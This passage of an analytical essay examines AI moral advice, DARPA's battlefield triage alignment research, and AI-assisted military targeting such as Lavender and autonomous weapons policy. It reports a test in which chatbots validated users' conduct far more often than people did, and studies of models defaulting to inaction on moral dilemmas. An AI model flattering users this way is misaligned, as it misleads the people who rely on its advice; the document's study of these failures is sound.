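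The biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the chatbot, but neither in the version without that training nor in one trained on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from only one family of models, but if the finding holds more widely, developers who reward answers that people like may be making moral advice less consistent without noticing.

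*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test that includes some newer models. It uses 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with opposite defaults. In one version of a dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and her friend is waiting for her permission to end its suffering. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless she stops him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" to giving permission and "no" to stopping him. Answering "no" to both means that the default determines whether the deer lives.

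| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Favoured the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The bias therefore persists in newer models, but its strength varies a good deal. A model with a low rate of double "no" answers can still be unreliable because it may favour intervention too readily, as Grok 4.3 does. The rates would be lower for ordinary questions, since the researchers selected dilemmas on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher had disagreed with itself. In a random sample of all the dilemmas they prepared, the five tested models answered "no" to both versions 7.5% of the time on average, against 16.6% in the selected set.

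The test also can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues distinguished, because doing nothing always corresponds to answering "no". A model that said "no" to everything would appear to have the strongest possible omission bias. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether the newer models are still more biased than humans are.

Asking models to reflect more sometimes made the problem worse. In a separate group of eight models, reasoning step by step before answering cut the average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. Having the models give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate of double "no" answers to 40%. Lee and colleagues suspect that once a model has given a cautious first answer, its later reasoning tends to support that answer.

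### Agreement, perceived quality and correctness

Studies of moral advice can measure whether a model agrees with people, whether people think well of its advice, or whether the advice is right. Evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) measured how closely language models agreed with people on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. People strongly preferred to spare the young, with an effect of 0.5 on the study's scale, compared with only 0.2 for most of the GPT-4o models. The models did badly on agreement, but someone who thinks that a person's age should not affect her claim to be saved would call their weaker preference an improvement on public opinion. The same person would reject the kidney weights, however accurately they predicted people's choices.

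Aharoni and Dillion measured how good participants thought the advice was, so even a rating of "correct" is only an opinion. People may also enjoy advice that does them no good. The Decoder reports on a test of eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, using 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong and thousands of other requests for advice. The models validated users far more often than people did. A user who is told she did what was right for her may well rate the chatbot highly, and may also be less likely to apologise.

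Correctness is the hardest to test because there is no answer key that everyone accepts, but checking for consistency can help. If a model advises someone to leave the meeting, then advises her to stay when only the wording of her question has changed, at least one of the answers is wrong on any moral theory, even if we don't know which.

Omission bias is less clear-cut, since many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The driver might reasonably believe that it is not her place to order the deer's death or to prevent it, and she could then answer "no" twice without contradicting herself. The result counts as a mistake only if the difference between acting and not acting doesn't matter morally in this case. A model can also be consistent and still give bad advice. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better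 decision makers*, warn against assuming that a less biased model decides better.

### Taking a machine's word for it

Some philosophers would see something wrong with depending on a chatbot's moral advice even if it were reliably correct, because of a problem they call moral testimony. You can simply believe a friend who tells you that the last train leaves at 11:40. But if she tells you that eating meat is wrong, and you give it up without any idea why, you seem to have missed something.

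The philosopher Alison Hills argues that moral understanding is missing. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can explain why in her own words and work out what to do when the circumstances change. Someone who has only taken another person's word may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, and she will have to go back to her adviser with the next difficult case. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a related point by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to become truly more capable.

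People have always taken moral advice from friends, priests and newspaper columnists, and we don't usually think worse of them for it. Sometimes deferring is clearly the better choice. A man who knows he becomes unfair when he is angry with his brother does well to follow his wife's advice about the inheritance, even if he can't yet see why she is right. It would be odd to tell him to act on his bad judgement for the sake of his moral development.

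Advice can also produce understanding if it comes with reasons that the person can assess. A chatbot may be better placed to do this than an AI judge. Tom could complain that the reasons printed on his order had not led to it. But someone who asks for advice can learn from a good argument even if the model reached its answer in some other way, because she can judge the argument for herself and does not have to follow the advice.

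However, that requires her to do the judging herself, and a fluent adviser makes it tempting not to. Aharoni and colleagues cite a study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, which found that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people's judgements even though it was inconsistent. If the wording of her question determines the answer, she will probably get plausible reasons for the side her wording favours, and she won't see the equally plausible reasons that a different wording would have produced for the other side.

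A friend's advice can be biased too, but other people ask different friends, while millions may consult the same model. If its advice is biased towards doing nothing, a great many people will stay in a bad job or leave a crime unreported. One simple precaution is to ask again with the default reversed. If the advice changes, she knows she can't rely on it, and she can compare the two sets of reasons herself.

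## Battlefield triage: delegating where experts disagree

After a gunman fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas in October 2017, more than 200 people with gunshot wounds arrived at one hospital, where a small team had to choose whom to treat first. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate triage decisions that have no established right answer. Combat medics face similar choices, often with fewer people and supplies.

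In 2022 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme to develop software that could make battlefield triage decisions. DARPA (2022) pointed out that two seasoned military leaders may choose differently in the same situation. If neither is wrong, nobody can score the software by counting its mistakes. The programme's premise is that a medic may still be willing to delegate to a system that decides as she, or someone she trusts, would.

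Matt Turek, the manager of In the Moment, expected the research to support both fully automated decisions and decisions that a person could override, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Smith and colleagues quote a programme description that refers to "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities". The programme copies priorities from a person to try to avoid Moor's objection to computers setting priorities among our basic values.

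### Describing a medic in numbers

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) lists six attributes on which decision-makers differ: following protocol, treating people alike, avoiding risk, continuing to care for current patients, favouring patients who behaved well ("moral desert") and saving as many people as possible. The list is based partly on interviews with triage experts.

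Each scenario poses a choice that separates people who score high on an attribute from people who score low. In one, an ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when the police say he is an armed robber who shot a shop clerk. The clerk is still in the shop, in equally serious condition, and the ambulance can take only one patient. Keeping the robber aboard counts as high on continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low.

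The later evaluations used a different list of attributes. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured how much medics tend to favour patients who were not to blame for the situation (merit focus), favour their own unit (affiliation focus), protect themselves from danger, and leave a patient to search for others. They report that these scores predicted what people did in a virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties, but they don't say how strongly.

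### Matching a system to a target

Hu and colleagues had cognitive scientists write 62 scenarios and label the options. They told language models to aim high or low on an attribute, and counted how often each model picked the option with the matching label. The best results came from Llama 2, a model from 2023:

| Instructions to Llama 2 (13B) | Correct when aiming high | Correct when aiming low |
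|---|---|---|
| No target | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Target described | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Target described, with a vote over ten runs | 83.0% | 86.4% |

The researchers had the model aim for the target five times and for its opposite five times, and counted each choice in the second group as a vote against that option. The first row adds up to 100% because any choice that misses the high target meets the low one. So the experiment measured how well the model followed instructions to be fair or unfair. It didn't show that the model could match a real medic, because it didn't include any medic's choices.

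In *ALIGN* (2025), Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues tried newer models on the same scenarios. Four general-purpose models averaged between 65.7% and 75.3%, no better than Llama 2 did without the vote. Two versions of Kaleido, a model designed to assess values, reached 80.7% and 82.6%. Both scored 100% on following protocol, but only three scenarios tested that. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), other researchers tried to match three leading models to one clinician's triage preferences, and the results varied considerably between models and methods.

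Kitware, a software company working on the programme, then stopped asking the language model to choose. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, describe the new procedure:

1. The system receives a target from 0 to 100 for an attribute, which can come from a medic's own score.
2. The language model reads a definition of the attribute and some worked examples, then rates how strongly each option expresses it.
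3. A formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the target.

This raised the average alignment score by 31% over a system that simply asked the model to choose. The score is one minus the gap between the target and the average value of the system's choices, so it can miss a lot of disagreement over individual choices. Suppose choosing a soldier from the medic's own unit has a value of 100 and choosing an adversary has a value of 10. A medic who chooses the soldier in five of ten scenarios averages 55. A system that makes the opposite choice in all ten also averages 55, so it would get a perfect score.

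### Two medics and two casualties

One scenario that Adams and colleagues describe takes place in a medical tent. A soldier from the medic's unit has substantial internal injuries, and an adversary has a severe puncture wound in his thigh. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. The affiliation value is 100 for treating the soldier and 10 for treating the adversary.

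Suppose the adversary is also likely to have a better quality of life afterwards, so that the choice depends on two attributes. The quality-of-life values and the two medics, Ruiz and Shaw, are invented.

| | Affiliation | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier first | 100 | 20 |
| Treat the adversary first | 10 | 90 |
| Ruiz's target | 90 | 60 |
| Shaw's target | 20 | 70 |

The simplest method is to add up the distances from the target. For Ruiz, the soldier is 10 + 40 = 50 away and the adversary is 80 + 30 = 110 away, so her system treats the soldier first. For Shaw, the soldier is 80 + 50 = 130 away and the adversary is 10 + 20 = 30 away, so hers treats the adversary first. The two systems use the same language model and the same ratings, and differ only in their targets. (Kitware's newer version also predicts how relevant each attribute is to the scenario.)

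This shows how the method can reproduce a disagreement between experts, but it may misrepresent Shaw. Her low affiliation score might mean that she ignores which army a patient belongs to and looks only at his injuries. The formula instead treats her as preferring the adversary, because her score of 20 is closer to his 10 than to the soldier's 100. Her system would therefore choose the adversary even if the soldier were bleeding to death, unless the language model allowed for the injuries in its ratings.

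The method also loses differences of degree. If Ruiz's quality-of-life target stays at 60, her system chooses the soldier whenever her affiliation target is above 60. Medics with affiliation targets of 65 and 100 would therefore get the same decision, although the medic at 65 might easily change her mind if the adversary were slightly worse off.

### Whether medics would delegate

In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions. McVay and colleagues tested this trust in 64 military medical staff, from a group of 75 people recruited for the study, mostly combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions made by a system that closely matched those attributes, a poorly matched one and an unmatched baseline. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

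Trust was only weakly correlated with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The delegation result looks stronger, because "delegators" who had to choose between the matched system and the baseline chose the matched one 85% of the time. That equals the programme's second-phase goal, which Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes as an increase from 60%. But a forced choice between two systems doesn't show that a medic would rather use either of them than decide for herself. The 85% figure also covers only "delegators", which may exclude participants who preferred not to delegate.

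Smith and colleagues ran a simpler test on 263 civilians without medical training. Participants made triage choices, then saw a simulated decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87, though the correlations were again weak. The regression doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision. Neither interaction between agreement and explanation was statistically significant, and leaving out the explanation seems to have reduced trust more among people who disagreed.

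British military medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, that gives no results. The medics reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" whose priorities did or didn't match their own, and learned only afterwards that it was AI. Hiding the AI keeps prejudice about machines out of the answers, but it also means the trial tested whether medics would delegate to a like-minded colleague. They might answer differently if they knew they were delegating to AI.

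### The same choice for different reasons

Two medics might both keep a robber in the ambulance, one because she has already begun treating him and the other because she refuses to judge patients by what they have done. When Hu and colleagues prompted Llama 2 to give high priority to continuing care, it gave both reasons, although only the first concerns continuing care.

Another scenario could distinguish the two medics' reasons. If the robber were still lying untreated on the pavement, only the second medic's reason would still apply. Enough such scenarios could reveal much about a medic's reasons, just as removing the tenant's evidence could reveal what a model's rent order depended on. But they can only reveal reasons the researchers thought to include. If the researchers overlooked unloading time, a medic who kept the robber aboard to save two minutes would appear to value continuity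 of care.

The system's explanations are a separate problem. The 2024 version chose by a vote among ten runs, then picked an explanation at random from the runs that had reached the winning answer. The newer version chooses by subtraction. If the adversary asked why he had to wait, an honest answer would be that Ruiz tends to put her own unit first. Like the Martian's answer to Tom, this would give the adversary no reason to accept the decision.

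### Whose priorities should govern

The medic is an obvious person to match the system to, since she would otherwise have made the decision herself. But her priorities may conflict with her orders. In the tent scenario, the unmatched baseline cited the rules of engagement and treated the adversary, while the system with an affiliation target of 90 treated the soldier. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. So the programme matches systems to individuals on how much affiliation should count, even though the law already settles that question.

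The scenario tests whether a system can follow a target, and doesn't imply that anyone would use that target in the field. But somebody still has to decide which attributes a system may copy, as *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out. An attribute's name can make this decision look easier than it is. Adams and colleagues call the preference for one's own unit "ingroup bias", which sounds like a fault to correct, while McVay and colleagues call a very similar attribute "affiliation focus", which sounds like a personal style.

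A commander has a better claim than the medic to settle questions that need one policy for the whole unit, such as how much danger medics should accept, but less claim to decide what a patient would consider a good quality of life. McVay and colleagues suggest that the method might one day support patient advocates by bringing a patient's own priorities into medical decisions. That could help in choosing between saving a leg and reducing the risk of death, but it can't settle which of two patients to treat first when both want to be first.

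Patients may also want something very different from a copy of the medic. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants associated freedom from bias with autonomous technology more often than with human decision-makers. A machine that copied Ruiz's loyalties would disappoint patients who hoped for an unbiased one.

Someone has to load Ruiz's or Shaw's profile into the software in advance, and should be able to defend the choice. Casualties' treatment already depends on which medic happens to reach them, but nobody plans that variation. An army that wanted to treat similar casualties alike would need a single profile, and would have to combine many people's values to create it, as the kidney researchers did.

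### Willingness and justification

DARPA describes its aim as AI that people are willing to trust and would not be foolish to trust. The delegation experiments mainly test whether people are willing. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) explains that whether it is wise to delegate depends on the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions available to it. For example, people sensibly delegate to financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more.

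For example, suppose one system shares all of Shaw's priorities but misjudges the injuries in 30 of 100 cases, and each misjudgement leads it to choose the wrong patient by her standards. It makes the choice she would want in the other 70. A second system's priorities would lead to a different choice in 10 of 100 cases, but it misjudges the injuries in only 5. If these problems occur independently, it makes the choice she would want in about 86 cases, including rare cases where the two errors cancel out. Shaw should prefer the second system, even though comparing priorities alone would favour the first.

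The text scenarios can't reveal this difference because they state the injuries. A real medic has to find out who is bleeding internally, and that question does have a right answer. Researchers could therefore test a system's medical judgement separately, then ask medics who know how each case turned out if they would still endorse the system's choices.

People's willingness to accept advice is a poor substitute for such tests. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that clinicians who trusted AI were more likely to accept its recommendations but often couldn't tell which were correct. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random advice made participants about 20% less accurate at identifying threats.

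Being unwilling to delegate can also be a mistake. If two medics have forty casualties and no machine to help them decide whom to treat first, the last patient may wait an hour to be assessed. A triage system could save lives there even if each medic would prefer her own judgement, provided it made better choices than treating people in the order they were found.

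## Choosing military targets

The US defence department has let machines fire weapons on their own since about 1980. These machines shoot at incoming missiles, and few people object to them. People object much more when software recommends which person to kill, or when a weapon attacks a target that nobody has looked at. Software handles different steps in each of these three cases.

| | Stopping missiles | Recommending people | Selecting and attacking |
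|---|---|---|---|
| What the software works out | Whether an object is an incoming missile | Who probably belongs to an armed group | Which object or person fits a description |
| What a person does at the time | Supervises, and can stop it | Approves or rejects each name | Perhaps nothing after switching it on |
| Time for a check | Seconds | Hours or days, in principle | Depends on the weapon |
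| Who suffers from a mistake | Often a friendly aircrew | The person named, and anyone near him | Whoever happened to fit |

### Missiles that arrive in seconds

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots at whatever is heading for the ship, but the crew can stop it. US officials told CNN that in January 2024 a cruise missile launched from Yemen got within about a mile of the American destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. At 300 metres a second, a typical speed for such missiles, it would have reached the ship in just over five seconds.

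A crew cannot usefully check a target in five seconds, so the human decision that matters comes earlier, when the crew judges that the area is clear enough to let the gun fire. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen survived, and investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too soon.

Patriot, a land-based system that fires at aircraft as well as ballistic missiles, has a harder job because friendly aircraft share the sky with its targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was probably not working. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to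 decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false track had appeared on the screen, and an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers without realising that it was in automatic mode.

So a person approved the first shot, while nobody meant to fire the second. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks that its designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. There would be about four false alarms to set beside the nine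 real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false, from a system that is right about aircraft 99.99% of the time. (The real figures would differ, since many flights never came near a Patriot.)

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootings, concluded that people are very poor at watching an automatic system and stepping in when it goes wrong. But giving the decision back to people doesn't guarantee a better one. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members, expecting an attack, had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing.

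### Lavender

Intelligence officers usually have more than a minute to choose a person as a target, so the case for leaving the work to software rests on the number of targets rather than speed. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system named Lavender in Gaza. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and said they had been involved in using AI to generate targets.

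According to these officers, Lavender gave most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. The army approved the list for wide use after someone checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% belonged to these groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that the army often bombed the men at home, and that in the first weeks it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

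The Israeli military denied most of this. It said it did not use an AI system that identified terrorists or predicted whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law. Both sides accept that the database existed and that analysts consulted it, but they disagree about whether it scored people and whether the analysts did any real checking. Nobody outside the military has published a test of the system, so the only evidence for the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds and the 10% error rate is what the officers said.

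Later reporting supports what Abraham's sources said about civilian deaths, but doesn't establish how much the army relied on Lavender's scores. In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said that it had continued to follow the law. The newspaper also found that officers often estimated how many civilians were in a building from a crude model based on phone use in the neighbourhood.

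If the error rate was 10% and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there. This figure differs from the number of wrongful deaths because the army did not attack everyone it had marked, and because families and neighbours died with correctly identified men. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant. One source complained that the developers had trained the system partly on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, some of whom were not fighters. Another said that the number of targets depended on the cut-off score the army chose. People chose the training data and the cut-off, and those choices affected thousands of people before any analyst saw a name.

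The 20-second check could hardly have corrected Lavender's mistakes. If the system marked a civil defence worker, or a man who had inherited a militant's phone, confirming that the target was male would not reveal the error. Even a careful reviewer would have needed separate evidence about what the man did, as the Allegheny hotline staff had about families. By the officers' account, a person approved every strike, but the procedure left so little to judge that the approval would have meant little even without automation bias.

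One officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added that the machine did the work coldly, which made it easier. He may have been right on both counts. Grief and revenge don't influence the system's output, but the people who use it may also find it easier to approve the next target.

Other armies also want speed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. With AI, a cell of about 20 people had matched the output of more than 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, says that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of their war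 with Iran, and that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. These totals don't show how carefully anyone considered each strike.

### Weapons that find their own targets

According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), a lethal autonomous weapon can attack using sensor data and a target description fixed in advance, so the person who activates it may not know what it will strike, or when and where. Such a weapon does not have to use AI. Some military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot may control them remotely and decide every use of force.

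It is hard to establish how often armies have used autonomous weapons against people. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, but it did not say that the drones had killed anyone that way. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. Both accounts could be true, because the same drone may be able to fly with or without a pilot, and investigators can't tell from the wreckage which it did.

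The Red Cross doubts that autonomous weapons can follow the existing laws of war. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, told WGCU that machines may misidentify such a soldier because they do not understand signals in context as a human does. She limited this warning to "the technology we are seeing", so her objection could weaken if the machines improved.

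### Whether a machine can wrong the person it kills

The argument from dignity would still apply however much the technology improved. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that killing someone is arbitrary unless a person with the authority to decide has considered whether there is good reason to kill him. That requires understanding what a human life is worth and what it means to end one. A machine can establish that a man matches a description, but it can't weigh the reasons for killing him with that understanding. On this view, letting a machine decide to kill him wrongs him even if he is a lawful target and a human soldier would have shot him too.

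Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar case to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He later stressed that a person targeted by a machine is reduced to data and loses even the faint hope of appealing to his killer's humanity. Heyns accepted that the weapons might one day comply with the law and save lives overall. But he wrote that if it was inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence could justify their use. This is about as pure a statement of the reserved-core view as anyone has made, and it resembles Susienka's view that defendants are owed recognition respect.

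Critics reply that a shell doesn't grasp the value of life either. Asaro could answer that the gunner does, and that he makes the decision. But a gunner who shells a wood rarely knows who is in it. He has judged that there is good reason to attack the wood, but hasn't considered any of the soldiers individually. A commander seems to make much the same kind of judgement when he sends an autonomous weapon for an hour into an area that he has good grounds to think holds only enemy troops. If the gunner respects his victims enough, it is hard to see why the commander doesn't. The Red Cross points to a real difference, that a bullet's path is predictable and an autonomous weapon's choice of target may not be. But predictability comes in degrees, and engineers can increase it.

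Landmines are a more awkward example, because a mine may explode under someone nobody chose as a target, years after it was laid. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument should probably say that mines wrong their victims in the same way. The Red Cross could consistently say so, since it has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but the campaign against them relied mainly on the injuries they caused to civilians, so the ban is weak evidence that governments accept an argument about dignity.

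The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, a critic of these weapons, warned in 2019 against relying on dignity alone, partly because people mean different things by it and other weapons violate it too. A pilot who bombs a building from several miles up doesn't look his victims in the eye. If 20 seconds' thought about a name on a screen is enough to respect a man's dignity, the requirement is very easy to meet. If it isn't enough, some killing by humans is also wrong by the same argument, as Asaro might well accept.

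The other main reply is that machines might kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a robot need not fire first to protect itself and would not act out of fear or anger. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Suppose 100 attacks by soldiers kill 20 civilians and 100 by machines kill 10. Anyone who insists on using soldiers has to justify the ten extra deaths to the people who would die, who might reasonably say they would rather live than have a human properly consider their deaths.

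That seems to me a stronger reply than the one about shells, but it needs evidence that nobody has published. Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of attacks, which machines may increase by making attacks easier. If an army used to kill 20 civilians in 100 attacks and now makes 250 attacks at half the old rate of deaths per attack, it kills 25. Abraham's sources described something like this, saying the army could attack thousands of junior militants whom it would earlier have thought not worth the effort of finding.

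### Weighing civilians against military advantage

The rule of proportionality would apply even to attacks by a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids an attack if the harm it may be expected to do to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The civilian harm and the military advantage are both predictions, and software may well make them better than people. Armies have used programs for decades to estimate how far a blast will reach. Deciding whether the predicted harm is excessive also requires a value judgement.

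Suppose an attack on a bridge would probably kill three civilians. In the morning, an enemy column is about to cross, and destroying the bridge would stop it from surrounding a town. By the afternoon, the column has turned back. The bridge, the bomb and the number of people nearby are the same, but the military advantage has almost gone, so an attack that may have been lawful that morning would now be unlawful. To detect this change, a system would need information about what the column was doing and why the bridge mattered to the commander's plan, and that plan may have changed since anyone last wrote it down.

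Somebody then has to weigh three lives against the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Cox raised the same difficulty about theories of what a judge ought to do. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. In *Galić* (2003), the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. This test is a standard, like the "reasonable" reduction in the tenant's rent, and it leaves no record of correct answers on which to train or test a machine.

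Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two military lawyers, proposed in 2013 that a commander decide in advance how much harm to civilians a weapon may cause for each type of target. The commander would choose a cautious limit and adjust it as the battle changed. The proposal works best where little is likely to change, for instance at sea, far from any civilians. In a town, people would have to update the limit so often that they might as well decide on each attack themselves.

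Human officers don't always weigh civilian deaths against military advantage either. With a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike, an officer can approve an attack without asking whether killing this militant, in this house, is worth these deaths. A limit can prompt judgement if harder cases go to a senior officer. But if officers treat it as permission for any strike below it, they have automated the proportionality test without a computer. So the difficulty of programming "excessive" is a good reason to keep people involved only if they have the time and the duty to consider what is excessive.

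### What the United States requires

Current US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every weapon. The paper also said that human judgement means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

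When the directive came out, an official told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases from sudden attack, such as Phalanx and Patriot. It doesn't apply to mines at all. The policy is close to the gradual view because it requires more scrutiny for some classes of weapon than for others.

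Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the ambiguous wording of the 2012 version and allows sales abroad, which would end the United States' exclusive control of the weapons. The ambiguity has some justification, since five seconds' warning and five days' planning call for different kinds of judgement. But it also lets an official who thinks that activating a swarm is enough judgement claim to comply. A Senate committee has since voted to put the requirement into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee's June 2026 draft also calls for systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The passages it quotes don't define "appropriate" any more closely.

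How a policy is applied may matter more than how it is worded. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by Congress's auditors, who surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing of the office that teaches the principles is more telling. It had filled three of its ten posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

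### The Red Cross and the UN talks

According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban two types of autonomous weapons, those with unpredictable effects and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. An autonomous gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal. The ban on targeting people fits the reserved-core view because it would apply however accurate the weapons became, while the ban on unpredictable weapons would matter less as engineers made them more reliable.

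States have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In late October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to ask the parties to move on to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

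The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished in the early hours of the 21st. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. By two in the morning, the draft proposed negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and a group of experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Løvold, whose publisher campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

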